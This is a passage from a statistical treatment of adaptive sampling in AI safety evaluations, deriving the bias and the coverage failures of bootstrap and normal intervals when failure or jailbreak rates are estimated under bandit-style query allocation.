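The formula describes an uneven correction of early errors. Suppose role-play fails more often in its first ten queries than its true failure rate would predict. The rule probably commits to it, and the 80 new queries shrink the early error to a ninth of its size. If role-play fails less often than its true rate would predict, the rule probably drops it and the error stays at full size. The early errors average zero before the rule chooses, so shrinking mostly the positive ones makes the average negative.

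In the example, the fraction in front is 80/90. The bias is −2.6 percentage points for role-play and −1.9 for translation, so their measured rates average 17.4% and 8.1%. The headline estimate, the unweighted mean of the two rates, averages 12.8%, while the true value is 15%.

For two arms with normally distributed outcomes, Chen and colleagues obtain a closed form. Let $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ be the variances of single outcomes, and let $v$ be the standard error of the difference between the two exploratory rates, so that $v^2 = (\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/m$. The bias of arm $k$ is then

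$$-\frac{T-2m}{T-m}\cdot\frac{\sigma_k^2}{m\,v}\;\varphi\!\left(\frac{p_1-p_2}{v}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the familiar bell curve. Pass-or-fail outcomes aren't normal, but the formula is a fair guide. It gives biases of −2.9 and −1.7 points for the example, and predicts that 25 exploratory queries per category instead of ten would reduce them to about −1.0 and −0.6. If the true rates differ, longer exploration makes $v$ smaller and moves $\varphi$ into its thin tail, which eventually removes the bias.

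If the rates are equal, $\varphi$ stays at its peak and the bias is at its largest. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, as the standard error does, so a larger budget doesn't make it smaller relative to the interval's width. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with two identical arms and a million observations. Their experiment splits the first half evenly, then gives the leading arm 90% of the second half. For outcomes with variance 1, the bias works out at about $-0.27/\sqrt T$, which is about 22% of an arm's standard error if that arm led and 15% if it didn't.

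Chen and colleagues also measured the bias under four rules, using pass-or-fail arms with true rates of 30% and 60%. For each rule, they ran 1,000 experiments of 100 queries each. The table gives the biases in percentage points. Its last column is the resulting bias in an unweighted average of the two rates.

| Rule | 30% arm | 60% arm | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, 10 queries each | −1.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 |
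| Upper confidence bound | −3.8 | −0.4 | −2.1 |
| Thompson sampling | −3.1 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | −5.1 | −8.3 | −6.7 |

Differences of a few tenths of a point could be simulation noise, but every entry is negative. The upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling usually settle on the 60% arm, which then gets so many queries that early errors hardly affect its estimate, so the bias is mainly in the other arm's estimate. Epsilon-greedy does worst because, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it gives the trailing arm only 2.5% of the queries. If the 60% arm starts with a few passes, the rule may use most of the budget before switching to it.

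### Which way the bias goes

Negative signs also appear with other rates. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that every arm's average is biased downward or unbiased if the rule meets two conditions. The first, Exploit, requires that a rule that picks an arm would still pick it if that arm's average were higher and everything else were the same. The second, Independence of Irrelevant Options, requires that when the rule passes over an arm, that arm's results don't affect which other arm it picks. With only two arms, Exploit is enough. The bias is zero only when an arm's own outcomes don't affect how often the rule tests it.

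Shin and colleagues need a weaker condition, which they call optimistic sampling. A rule meets this condition if raising any one outcome of an arm, with everything else fixed, never reduces the number of times the rule tests that arm. Greedy rules, epsilon-greedy, upper-confidence-bound rules and Thompson sampling all do. Because of the downward bias, an evaluator who looks for weaknesses by counting each failure as a reward tends to underestimate how often each category fails.

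Nie and colleagues give a case that one can check by hand. A greedy rule tests two arms once each, then spends a third query on whichever did better, with ties going to arm 1. The biases are

$$-\tfrac12\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac12\,p_2(1-p_2)(1-p_1).$$

If both arms fail 1% of the time, the first arm's measured rate has negligible bias, but the second arm's averages 0.51%, about half the true rate. The arms differ only in how the tie rule treats them. When failures are rare, most early comparisons are ties at zero failures, so an arbitrary detail such as the order of the categories in a list can determine which category looks safer.

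Averaging over categories doesn't cancel these errors. When Nie and colleagues ran four common rules on five arms for 100 rounds, at least three of the five averages were too low in 59% to 74% of runs, depending on the rule. If the errors were independent and symmetric, this would happen in 50% of runs.

The rule for stopping and the choice of which result to report can instead bias the estimated rate upward. Shin and colleagues consider an experimenter who tests an arm until the first success, which in an evaluation corresponds to the model's first failure. The reported rate is then 1 divided by the number of queries, and its average is $p\ln(1/p)/(1-p)$, or 25.6% when the true rate is 10%. Reporting only the arm with the highest average also biases the result upward. When adaptive sampling, stopping and selection all affect the estimate, the sign of the net bias depends on the procedure.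 Shin and colleagues prove that it is positive for the arm reported by lil'UCB, an upper-confidence-bound method that stops once one arm has received far more samples than the rest combined.

Even in a single evaluation with a fixed budget, the bias can differ in sign between the arm that the rule kept and the one it dropped. *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) shows that the bias given a particular event can have the opposite sign from the overall bias. This happens in the two-category example. The table shows the average measured rate after the rule commits to a category, after it abandons it, and over all evaluations.

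| Category | True rate | Kept | Abandoned | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 20% | 20.4% | 9.3% | 17.4% |
| Translation | 10% | 10.9% | 7.1% | 8.1% |

The kept category looks slightly worse than it is, while the abandoned one looks safer than it is by a much larger margin, because no later queries correct its early results. When the rule abandons role-play, the reported failure rate is on average less than half the true one. In a third of those cases, role-play has no failures in its ten queries, so resampling within the category gives an interval from 0 to 0. Under a fixed plan of ten queries, role-play would have no failures only 11% of the time. A low failure rate in a category that the evaluator dropped early is therefore weak evidence that the category is safe.

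### Extra runs where the first two disagree

The bias may be small compared with the width of the interval when there are two arms, but it can far exceed that width when there are a thousand. Suppose a bank has 1,000 prompts, each of which fails 10% of the time. The evaluator runs every prompt twice, then adds eight runs for each prompt whose first two results disagree, taking two matching results as a sign that a prompt behaves consistently. The evaluator then computes a failure rate for each prompt and averages the 1,000 rates.

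Two runs disagree with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The expected results are as follows.

| First two runs | Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total failures | Average prompt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 810 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| One pass, one failure | 180 | 10 | 324 | 18% |
| Both fail | 10 | 2 | 20 | 100% |

A prompt in the middle row has one failure from its first two runs and 0.8 expected failures from the next eight, which makes 1.8 in ten. The average over all prompts is

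$$0.81 \times 0 + 0.18 \times 0.18 + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.0424,$$

or about 4.2%. After the first two runs the average was correct. The middle group had a rate of 50% at that point, and $0.18 \times 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.10$. The additional runs correctly lowered those 180 prompts towards 10%, but the 810 prompts with a misleading rate of zero got no additional runs to raise them. The covariance formula agrees. Each prompt gets 3.44 runs on average, and the covariance between its rate and its number of runs is 0.198, so the bias is $-0.198/3.44 = -0.058$.

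The evaluator now bootstraps by redrawing whole prompts, each with all its runs. The standard deviation of the prompt rates is 0.124, so the standard error of their average is 0.39 percentage points and a typical 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 5.0%. The true rate of 10% is far above this interval. A one-sided 95% upper bound would typically be 4.9%.

This failure comes entirely from bias, not from dependence between prompts. The rule decides about each prompt using only that prompt's own runs, so the 1,000 prompt records are iid and the bootstrap measures their variability correctly. But redrawing prompts cannot detect the bias, because every resample has the same bias. Adding prompts makes the interval more misleading, because it narrows around the wrong number. With 10,000 prompts, it runs from 4.0% to 4.5%.

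For a general failure rate $p$, the bias of this rule is $0.8\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is negative below 50%, zero at 50% and positive above. The rule allocates by disagreement rather than by failures, so it doesn't satisfy the condition for optimistic sampling. But when failures are rare, a prompt with a failure usually shows disagreement too, so allocating by variance is much the same as allocating by failures. At a true rate of 1%, the prompt average is about 0.22%, and the relative error is greatest for the safest models.

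Evaluators already use similar rules. Saha and colleagues allocate queries by estimated variance, then report the plain average of all the scores for each prompt and response pair. Their experiments are much less exposed to bias than the example, because the method started with about 20 scores for each of 1,000 pairs and aimed to keep the largest error on any one pair small, not to put an interval around the overall average. Their scores were also ratings on a scale. If such ratings are spread symmetrically around their mean, a high average doesn't go with a high variance and this source of bias largely disappears, but data on rare failures are extremely lopsided.

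### The pooled failure rate

Pooling all the runs would have worked in the last example. The 344 expected failures in 3,440 expected runs make exactly 10%. It works because every prompt has the same failure rate, so it doesn't matter which prompts the extra runs went to. Real prompts differ, and then the pooled rate settles near

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,E[N_i]}{\sum_i E[N_i]},$$

which is an average of the true rates weighted by how many runs each prompt can expect. A rule that favours failing prompts raises their weight.

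In a second bank of 1,000 prompts, 900 never fail and 100 fail half the time, so the true average failure rate is 5%. Under the same rule, the first two runs always agree for the 900 safe prompts, which use 1,800 runs. The first two runs disagree for half of the other 100, so this group averages six runs per prompt, or 600 in total, and 300 of those runs fail. The pooled rate is $300/2{,}400 = 12.5\%$, which is 2.5 times the true average. A bootstrap that redraws whole prompts and recomputes the pooled rate gives an interval of about 10% to 15%.

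The average of prompt rates happens to be correct for this bank, because its bias is zero for prompts that never fail and for prompts that fail half the time. This reverses the result for the first bank, where the pooled rate was correct and the average of prompt rates was not. An evaluator who doesn't know the failure rates can't tell which case applies, and often both estimators are wrong. If the 100 risky prompts fail 20% of the time instead, the true average is 2%, but the average of prompt rates is about 1.2% and the pooled rate is about 4.0%. A gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, but the true average need not lie between them, since it equaled the pooled rate in the first bank.

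Using only the first two runs of every prompt would give an unbiased estimate for all three banks, but it would discard the rest of the data. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps all the data and avoids the bias. It runs every task equally often in a pilot, then uses the results to decide how many further runs each task gets, with a minimum of one. It averages the task rates separately for the pilot and the new runs, and combines the two averages with a weight fixed before the evaluation. The pilot average is unbiased because its run counts were fixed in advance. The second average is also unbiased, because it uses only new runs, whose counts were set before any of their outcomes were seen. For 100 tasks and an average of eight runs per task, the design uses four pilot runs per task and gives the pilot a weight of 0.48.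 Across 107 model-benchmark combinations, the method reduced the variance of the score relative to uniform testing by an average of 12.8% at eight runs per task and 33.6% at 64.

The disagreement rule needs only a small change to fit this scheme. Prompts whose first two runs agree get one new run, prompts whose first two runs disagree get eight, and the evaluator weights the two stages equally. The expected estimate for the first bank is then 10%, and the change requires 820 additional queries. Weighting each prompt's stages by their numbers of runs would reintroduce a bias, because it gives the plain average of all the prompt's runs.

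## What the pairs bootstrap reproduces on adaptive data and what it loses

Suppose the two-category evaluation committed to role-play and ended with 18 failures in 90 role-play queries and 1 failure in 10 translated queries. The measured failure rates are 20% and 10%, so the estimate of their average is 15%. To get an interval around that estimate, the evaluator runs the pairs bootstrap on the 100 records.

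### One resample of an adaptive evaluation

The computer draws 100 records with replacement. One resample might contain 87 role-play records with 16 failures and 13 translation records with 2 failures. The resampled failure rates are then 18.4% and 15.4%, and the resampled estimate is 16.9%.

The allocation rule could not have produced this resample, because it gives translation either 10 queries or 90. In the bootstrap, each draw has a 10% chance of picking a translation record, so the number of translation records follows a binomial distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. It falls between 5 and 16 in about 96% of resamples. In repetitions of the evaluation itself, translation gets 90 queries about 27% of the time.

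The pairs bootstrap also loses the link between an arm's results and its count, which is more serious. In real repetitions, translation's measured rate is lower on average when translation ends with 10 queries than when it ends with 90. In the bootstrap, the expected rate is 10% whether the resample holds 5 translation records or 16. Chen and colleagues describe the ordinary bootstrap as giving the observations random multinomial weights, and those weights don't depend on the outcomes.

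Since the resampled count and the resampled rate are uncorrelated, the covariance formula for the bias gives zero. The resampled estimates average 15%, the same as the original estimate, so the bootstrap estimate of bias that software prints will be roughly zero, although the actual bias of this rule is −2.2 percentage points.

A resample also loses the order of the queries. It doesn't record which 20 came first, so a rule has no early lead to act on. Resampling separately within each category kept the counts right under a fixed plan, but it doesn't help here, because it holds translation at 10 records every time and restores neither the order nor the link.

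The resamples preserve each arm's observed failure rate, the variance of its outcomes and, roughly, its count. The ordinary normal interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\, s/\sqrt N$, uses the same three quantities. This suggests that the bootstrap and normal intervals should agree once the counts are large.

### The limit of the resampled average

They do agree, and the argument below is a derivation that puts known theorems together, not a theorem from a single paper. Take one arm with true failure rate $p$. Out of a budget of $T$ queries it received $N$, with observed rate $\hat p$ and $s^2 = \hat p(1-\hat p)$. Stars mark the same quantities in a resample, and the studentised resampled error is

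$$t^* = \frac{\sqrt{N^*}\,(\hat p^* - \hat p)}{s^*}.$$

The claim is that if $N$ grows without limit as the budget grows, the distribution of $t^*$ given the data tends to a standard normal, whatever the allocation rule.

The derivation assumes that the arm's outcomes are independent draws with a fixed rate $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, represent each arm's outcomes as an endless list drawn in advance. The rule reveals the next entry each time it selects the arm, so it determines how many entries are revealed but can't change their values.

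1. Given the data, $N^*$ is binomial with $T$ draws and probability $N/T$. Its mean is $N$ and its variance is at most $N$, so the ratio $N^*/N$ tends to 1 as $N$ grows.
2. Given that $N^* = m$, the resampled outcomes are $m$ independent draws from the arm's observed outcomes. The number of failures among them is binomial with $m$ draws and probability $\hat p$. How the rule arrived at $N$ no longer matters.
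3. The observed rate $\hat p$ tends to $p$. By the law of large numbers, the running average of almost every list settles at $p$, so it also does so at whatever late position the rule stops reading.
4. A binomial count is approximately normal when the number of draws is large and the probability stays away from 0 and 1. Therefore $t^*$ tends to a standard normal.

If the grader gives scores on a scale, step 4 needs a more general theorem. *A Survey of Limit Laws for Bootstrapped Sums* (Csörgő and Rosalsky, 2003) reports one for independent data with finite variance. For almost every data sequence, the studentised mean of a resample tends to a standard normal, provided the resample size stays in proportion to the sample size. Because this holds along almost every sequence, it also holds wherever the rule stops.

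The same reasoning does not extend to the real error, $\sqrt N(\hat p - p)/s$, which need not be normal. The central limit theorem describes the error at a fixed position across many lists. Along any single list, the standardised error keeps fluctuating above and below zero however long the list gets, and a stopping rule that depends on outcomes can tend to stop reading when the error is low. The bootstrap avoids this problem only because its draws are made after the allocation ends.

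### What this means for the interval

In large samples, the 2.5% and 97.5% points of $t^*$ are close to −1.96 and 1.96, so the studentised bootstrap interval matches the normal interval. The percentile and basic intervals also converge to the normal interval, because the resampled errors are nearly symmetric with spread $s/\sqrt N$. A bootstrap interval or one-sided bound from adaptive data therefore has its stated coverage in large samples exactly when the corresponding normal interval or bound does.

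As a technical exception, the slight difference between the two intervals at any finite budget could matter if the real standardised error often fell right at the cut-off. An evaluator could cause this by testing until the normal interval just excluded a chosen failure rate. It isn't a concern with a fixed budget and the usual allocation rules.

Each observation in adaptive data depends on the whole history. The derivation shows that this dependence doesn't stop the bootstrap from working if the normal approximation still holds. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) remarks that the bootstrap is not directly applicable to adaptive data because of this dependence, which is a sound warning but less precise.

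*Bootstrap, wild bootstrap, and asymptotic normality* (Mammen, 1992) proves a similar equivalence for independent data, in which the bootstrap of an average works if and only if the normal approximation with estimated variance works. The paper also gives an example where both fail. Each of $n$ outcomes equals 1 with probability $1/n$ and 0 otherwise, so the number of ones is approximately Poisson with mean 1 when $n$ is large. About 37% of such data sets contain no ones. An evaluation of a very safe model looks much like this, so the bootstrap needs the number of failures to grow, as well as the number of queries.

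The result extends to a weighted average over a fixed set of arms if every arm's count grows. Given the counts, the bootstrap redraws each arm's outcomes independently, and the sum of approximately normal errors is approximately normal. The result doesn't cover the bank of 1,000 prompts with two or ten runs each, because most of its arms never get more than two runs.

The real error is normally distributed under some allocation rules, because each arm's share of the queries approaches a fixed value as the budget grows. This property is called stability. Explore-then-commit lacks it when two arms are equally bad.

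### Two arms with the same failure rate

Cho and colleagues use a version of explore-then-commit that splits the first half of the budget evenly between two arms, then spends the second half on the arm with the higher average. Each arm therefore gets either a quarter or three quarters of the queries. If both arms have the same failure rate, each is equally likely to be chosen, however large the budget.

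Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the standardised errors of the two arms after exploration, and $Z_3$ the standardised error of the later queries. In the limit these are independent standard normals. Let $I = 1$ if $Z_1 \ge Z_2$, so that the rule keeps arm 1, and $I = 0$ otherwise. Cho and colleagues give the limit for a failure rate of one half. With a general standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ it becomes

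$$\sqrt T\,(\hat p_1 - p) \;\to\; 2\sigma\,\frac{Z_1 + I\sqrt2\,Z_3}{1 + 2I}.$$

Dividing the error by the usual standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{N_1}$ gives the quantity that a normal interval assumes to be standard normal:

$$W = \begin{cases} Z_1 & \text{if the rule drops arm 1},\\[2pt] (Z_1+\sqrt2\,Z_3)/\sqrt3 & \text{if the rule keeps it.}\end{cases}$$

Without the selection, each line would be a standard normal variable. The selection changes this because dropping occurs at low values of $Z_1$ and keeping at high ones.

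The density of $W$ follows from asking how likely each case is at a given value $w$. If $Z_1 = w$, the rule drops arm 1 when $Z_2$ exceeds $w$, which has probability $\Phi(-w)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $(Z_1+\sqrt2 Z_3)/\sqrt3 = w$, then $Z_1 - Z_2$ is normal with mean $w/\sqrt3$ and variance $5/3$, so the rule keeps arm 1 with probability $\Phi(w/\sqrt5)$. Adding the two cases gives

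$$f(w) = \varphi(w)\left[\Phi(-w) + \Phi(w/\sqrt5)\right].$$

Although $f$ is not a normal density, the brackets at $w$ and $-w$ add up to 2, so $f(w) + f(-w) = 2\varphi(w)$, as for a standard normal. The absolute value of the standardised error therefore has exactly the distribution used to construct the interval, though positive and negative errors of the same size are not equally likely. In the limit, a two-sided 95% interval for either arm has exactly 95% coverage.

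One-sided bounds don't benefit from this symmetry. The 95% upper bound is too low when $W < -1.645$, which has probability 5.8% by numerical integration of the density. The 95% lower bound is too high when $W > 1.645$, which has probability 4.2%. The table splits these figures by what the rule did with the arm, with each entry given as a share of all evaluations.

| What happened to the arm | Upper bound too low | Lower bound too high |
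|---|---|---|
| Dropped (half of evaluations) | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Kept (half of evaluations) | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Total | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The integration can be checked against a closed form for the first entry, which is the probability that $Z_1$ is below −1.645 and also below $Z_2$, or $(1 - 0.95^2)/2 = 4.875\%$. Since the rule drops the arm half the time, the upper bound for a dropped arm is too low in 9.75% of cases, nearly twice the stated rate. For a kept arm it is too low in only 1.8% of cases. A nominal 95% upper bound for a dropped attack style therefore has about 90% coverage, even with a very large budget.

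### The average of the two rates

The one-sided error is larger for the unweighted average of the two rates, because the lower early result keeps its full error whichever arm the rule picks.

The same calculation gives the density of the average's standardised error at the tie as $2\varphi(w)\,\Phi(-w/\sqrt5)$. Again the density's values at $w$ and $-w$ sum to $2\varphi(w)$, so the two-sided interval still has 95% coverage. But the 95% upper bound is too low in 8.2% of evaluations, while the lower bound is too high in only 1.8%. The standardised error has mean −0.33, compared with −0.12 for a single arm.

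Checking how often the method's two-sided intervals contain the truth would reveal no problem, even though the upper bound used in a safety claim would fail more than one and a half times as often as it should.

### When the rates differ slightly

Two categories rarely have identical failure rates, so the important quantity is the gap between their rates relative to the noise in the exploration phase. The standard error of the difference between the two exploratory rates is $\sigma\sqrt{8/T}$. With failure rates around 10%, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points for a budget of 1,000 queries and 0.27 points for 100,000.

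Let $d$ be the true gap in units of that standard error, positive if arm 1 has the higher rate. If $d$ stays fixed while the budget grows, the gap itself shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, and the density for arm 1 becomes

$$f_d(w) = \varphi(w)\left[1 - \Phi(w+\sqrt2\,d) + \Phi\!\left(\frac{w+\sqrt6\,d}{\sqrt5}\right)\right].$$

Numerically integrating this density and the corresponding density for the average gives the share of evaluations in which a 95% upper bound is too low.

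| Gap in standard errors | Riskier arm | Safer arm | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.5% |

For the riskier arm, a small gap is worse than a tie. At a gap of one standard error, the rule drops the riskier arm in only 16% of evaluations, but only because that arm produced unusually few failures. In those evaluations, the evaluator picks the wrong category as the main weakness, and the upper bound for the riskier arm is too low 23% of the time.

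Two-sided coverage for a single arm is no longer exact when the arms are not tied. At a gap of one standard error, it falls to about 94.2% for the riskier arm and rises to about 95.8% for the safer arm. For the average of the two, it remains 95% at every gap.

For a fixed gap, $d$ grows with the budget and the problem goes away. Cho and colleagues show that the error of the arm with the higher rate then tends to a normal distribution with the variance expected from three quarters of the budget. But no budget is large enough to make the bootstrap safe for every gap. Some gap is always about one standard error wide, and for that gap the riskier arm's upper bound still fails 6.5% of the time.

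Statisticians call this a failure of uniform convergence. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021) explain in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* that if an interval is valid for each fixed set of true rates but not uniformly, then at every sample size there is some set of rates for which coverage falls short by at least a fixed amount. The evaluator doesn't know the true rates, so can't rule out that they are such a set. The earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues says this problem makes the bootstrap unreliable, as well as normal approximations.

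### How far the example generalises

Shorter exploration makes the one-sided errors larger. If the rule explores each arm with a tenth of the budget, as in the running example, the kept arm ends with nine times as many queries as the dropped one. At a tie, the upper bound is then too low in 6.4% of evaluations for a single arm and 9.3% for the average. As the exploration share shrinks towards zero, these rates approach 7.4% and 9.75%. All these figures are limits for large budgets, in which even the exploration phase contains many failures. With ten exploratory queries per category, the small-sample problems of the percentile interval are a further source of error.

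The downward bias also appears under upper-confidence-bound rules. For the standard UCB1 rule, Wang and colleagues prove that when several arms tie for the highest rate, the upper bound fails too often and the lower bound too rarely. In a two-sided interval, the two errors cancel to leading order. In their example with three tied arms, 1,000 queries and a standard deviation of 0.99, the formula gives a one-sided error rate of 6.8% instead of the nominal 5%. With 10,000 queries, the rate is still 6.6%.

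Those figures overstate the problem for pass-or-fail evaluations. The excess over 5% is proportional to the standard deviation of a single outcome, which is at most 0.5 when outcomes are 0 or 1. At 1,000 queries, the formula gives about 5.9% for three tied arms that each fail half the time, and about 5.4% for two arms that each fail 10% of the time. These figures are rough because the proof assumes normally distributed outcomes. They also apply to one arm at a time. In an average over several tied arms, the downward biases add up while the random errors partly cancel, so the bias is larger relative to the random error.

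Near-ties also matter under UCB1. Wang and colleagues conjecture that arms behave as if tied when the gaps between them are small compared with $\sqrt{\log T}/\sqrt T$. This range is somewhat wider than under explore-then-commit, where the critical gap is of order $1/\sqrt T$.

The exact two-sided coverage does not carry over to every rule. It holds for explore-then-commit because the final counts depend only on which arm was ahead, not on the size of its lead. For the same reason, if the rule explores both arms equally, the standardised difference between the two measured rates is exactly normal in the limit, whatever the gap. An evaluator who only wants to compare the two categories can therefore use the ordinary interval after this design.

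Under Thompson sampling, the later counts depend on the size of the early lead. Zhang and colleagues prove that the standardised difference is therefore not normally distributed when the true difference is zero, even with unlimited data and only two batches of queries. They warn that intervals that assume normality can have coverage below the stated rate. The derivation above implies that a pairs bootstrap of the same data would have the same problem.

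The sizes of the errors don't generalise either. The miss rates of 5.8% and 8.2% come from two arms with many queries each. With many arms and few queries per arm, as in the earlier bank of 1,000 prompts, the same kind of bias can put the true value far outside the interval.

### Why more resamples or a studentised version do not help

Drawing 100,000 resamples instead of 1,000 reduces the random error in the bootstrap's percentiles. In the tied example, those percentiles approach the values that give a 5.8% miss rate, so the extra resamples make the bound more precise without correcting it. Making each resample larger doesn't correct it either. *Another look at Bootstrapping the Student t-statistic* (2012) shows that as a single resample grows, its mean and variance converge to those of the observed sample. A larger resample therefore reproduces the bias that the adaptive rule introduced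 into the sample mean.

Studentising seems more promising, because it corrects for differences in precision between data sets. In the tied example, the standard error of an arm's rate is $2\sigma/\sqrt T$ if the rule dropped the arm and about $1.15\sigma/\sqrt T$ if the rule kept it. Which one applies is random at any budget, so without studentising, the bootstrap distribution of the scaled error has no single limit. *Inference under random limit bootstrap measures* (2019) studies bootstraps with random limits and gives conditions under which they are still valid on average over data sets.

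The random width causes harm because it is correlated with the sign of the error. A dropped arm has both a wide interval and an estimate that is usually too low. The exact two-sided coverage at the tie shows that random width alone is harmless. Dividing by the standard error puts the two cases on the same scale but doesn't remove the correlation, and the lower tail of $W$ is still too heavy even though $W$ is already studentised.

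The BCa interval, which is meant to correct for bias, fails for a similar reason. It estimates bias from the share of resampled estimates that fall below the original estimate. On adaptive data this share tends to one half, just as it does under a fixed plan, so the bias correction tends to zero. To detect the bias, the bootstrap would have to rerun the allocation rule inside each resample so that the simulated outcomes influence the simulated counts.

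## What the residual bootstrap adds and where it goes wrong

The residual bootstrap doesn't rerun the allocation rule either. It keeps the arm of every query fixed, so it treats the query counts as if the evaluator had chosen them in advance. This avoids the random counts of the pairs bootstrap, but it can put the wrong amount of noise on each arm, especially after a rule has used most of the budget on a few arms.

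### Holding the counts at 90 and 10

The earlier example evaluation ended with 18 failures in 90 role-play queries and 1 failure in 10 translated ones. If the computer draws each query's new residual only from that query's category, which is the same as resampling outcomes within each category, the standard error for translation is 9.5 percentage points. The pairs bootstrap gives about 10.0 because its translation count varies around ten. Neither method accounts for the 27% of real evaluations in which translation gets 90 queries.

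Translation's measured rate is too low on average in evaluations that ended with the same split. The bootstrap doesn't reproduce this error, so the fixed counts aren't justified even if the interval is meant to describe only those evaluations.

In large samples, the arm-specific residual bootstrap reduces to the normal approximation, for the same reason the pairs bootstrap does. It therefore has the same one-sided errors when two arms tie or nearly tie under explore-then-commit.

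### Pooling residuals after the budget has concentrated

The standard residual bootstrap draws from the residuals of all arms together. Suppose one category fails 2% of the time and gets 50 queries, while another fails 50% of the time and gets 1,000. This is roughly the split that epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ produces once it has found the riskier category. The variance of the pooled residuals is about

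$$\frac{50 \times 0.0196 + 1000 \times 0.25}{1050} = 0.239,$$

which is almost entirely the noise of the riskier category. The table compares the standard errors.

| Quantity | Correct | Pooled residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the 2% category (50 queries) | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Rate of the 50% category (1,000 queries) | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Unweighted average of the two | 0.013 | 0.035 |

The errors from pooling canceled in the average when the counts were equal, but here they make the standard error of the average 2.8 times too large.

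Pooling is conservative in this case. If the safer category has one failure in its 50 queries, the pooled bootstrap gives a 95% upper bound of about 13%, while the exact Clopper–Pearson bound for a fixed plan is 9.1%. Resampling within the category gives only 6%, because the percentile method performs poorly on small samples.

Pooling the residuals can also make an interval too narrow. Suppose a jailbreak that works 98% of the time gets 1,000 queries, and another that works half the time gets 50. The pooled standard error for the second jailbreak is 0.025, but the correct one is 0.071. A nominal 95% interval for its success rate would contain the true value only about half the time, even without any bias from the allocation.

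Some rules concentrate the budget further. With the upper-confidence-bound index from earlier and $C = \ln 1050$, the 2% category would get about 22 of the 1,050 queries, and it has a 64% chance of passing all 22. Its own residuals are then all zero, so the arm-specific interval has zero width. Pooling residuals may seem to fix this, but the resulting width comes from the other category's noise. An exact binomial bound is a better way to handle a sample with no failures, though it doesn't correct the effect of adaptive allocation.

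### The wild bootstrap

The wild bootstrap also keeps each arm's noise separate. It leaves every residual with its own query and multiplies it by a random number. *Residual Bootstrap Exploration for Bandit Algorithms* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes it for a single arm with $s$ outcomes.

1. Compute the arm's average and the residuals $e_1, \dots, e_s$.
2. Draw an independent weight $w_i$ for each residual from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, such as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
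3. Add the average of the products $w_i e_i$ to the arm's average.

The new average has variance $\sum_i e_i^2/s^2$. For pass-or-fail outcomes this equals $\hat p(1-\hat p)/s$, the usual variance for that arm, so the wild bootstrap corrects the error caused by pooling.

A correct variance doesn't guarantee a good interval when failures are rare. With one failure in 50 queries, one residual is 0.98 and the other 49 are −0.02. If the weights are $\pm1$, the resampled rate depends almost entirely on the sign given to the large residual, so the rates cluster near 0% and 4%. The 95th percentile of these rates is about 4.3%, less than half the exact bound. Normally distributed weights raise it only to about 5.3%. The wild bootstrap therefore has no clear advantage over resampling within each category for estimating separate category rates. It is more useful in regressions, where a prompt's combination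 of features may occur only once.

Wang and colleagues used these resampled averages to choose arms, not to build intervals. Always testing the arm with the highest resampled average explored too little, so they added two large artificial residuals to each arm. At the setting they recommend for unbounded rewards, this multiplies the variance of the resampled average by about 5.5 once an arm has many outcomes. A confidence interval built from these resamples would be more than twice as wide as the ordinary one.

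### Regression on prompt features

An evaluator with thousands of different prompts may not have enough queries to estimate a rate for each. A regression can instead relate failure to features such as difficulty, topic and length. Let $x_t$ be the vector of $d$ features of query $t$, and suppose that

$$Y_t = x_t^\top\beta + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the error $\varepsilon_t$ averages zero given the history and the chosen prompt. Adaptive allocation means that $x_t$ may depend on all earlier outcomes. The least-squares estimator is

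$$\hat\beta = S_T^{-1}\sum_{t=1}^T x_tY_t, \qquad S_T = \sum_{t=1}^T x_tx_t^\top,$$

and its error is $\hat\beta-\beta = S_T^{-1}\sum_t x_t\varepsilon_t$. If the features merely indicate which arm each query used, $S_T$ is a diagonal matrix of query counts and $\hat\beta$ is the list of arm averages. The earlier problem with random counts is thus a special case of a random $S_T$.

Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, studied this setting. As Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression*, summarize the results, $\hat\beta$ converges to $\beta$ if the smallest eigenvalue of $S_T$ grows without limit and faster than the logarithm of the largest. With two arms, this means that the smaller count must outgrow the logarithm of the larger. For $\hat\beta$ to be approximately normal, Lai and Wei use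 a much stricter condition. There must be non-random positive definite matrices $B_T$ such that

$$B_T^{-1}S_T \to I \quad\text{in probability}.$$

This is the matrix form of stability. With arms, each arm's count must approach a predictable value in relative terms. With general features, how they occur together must also become predictable. Suppose an adaptive search always uses the same number of long prompts, but in some repetitions most of them are difficult and in others most are easy. The correlation between length and difficulty then changes between repetitions, so the condition fails.

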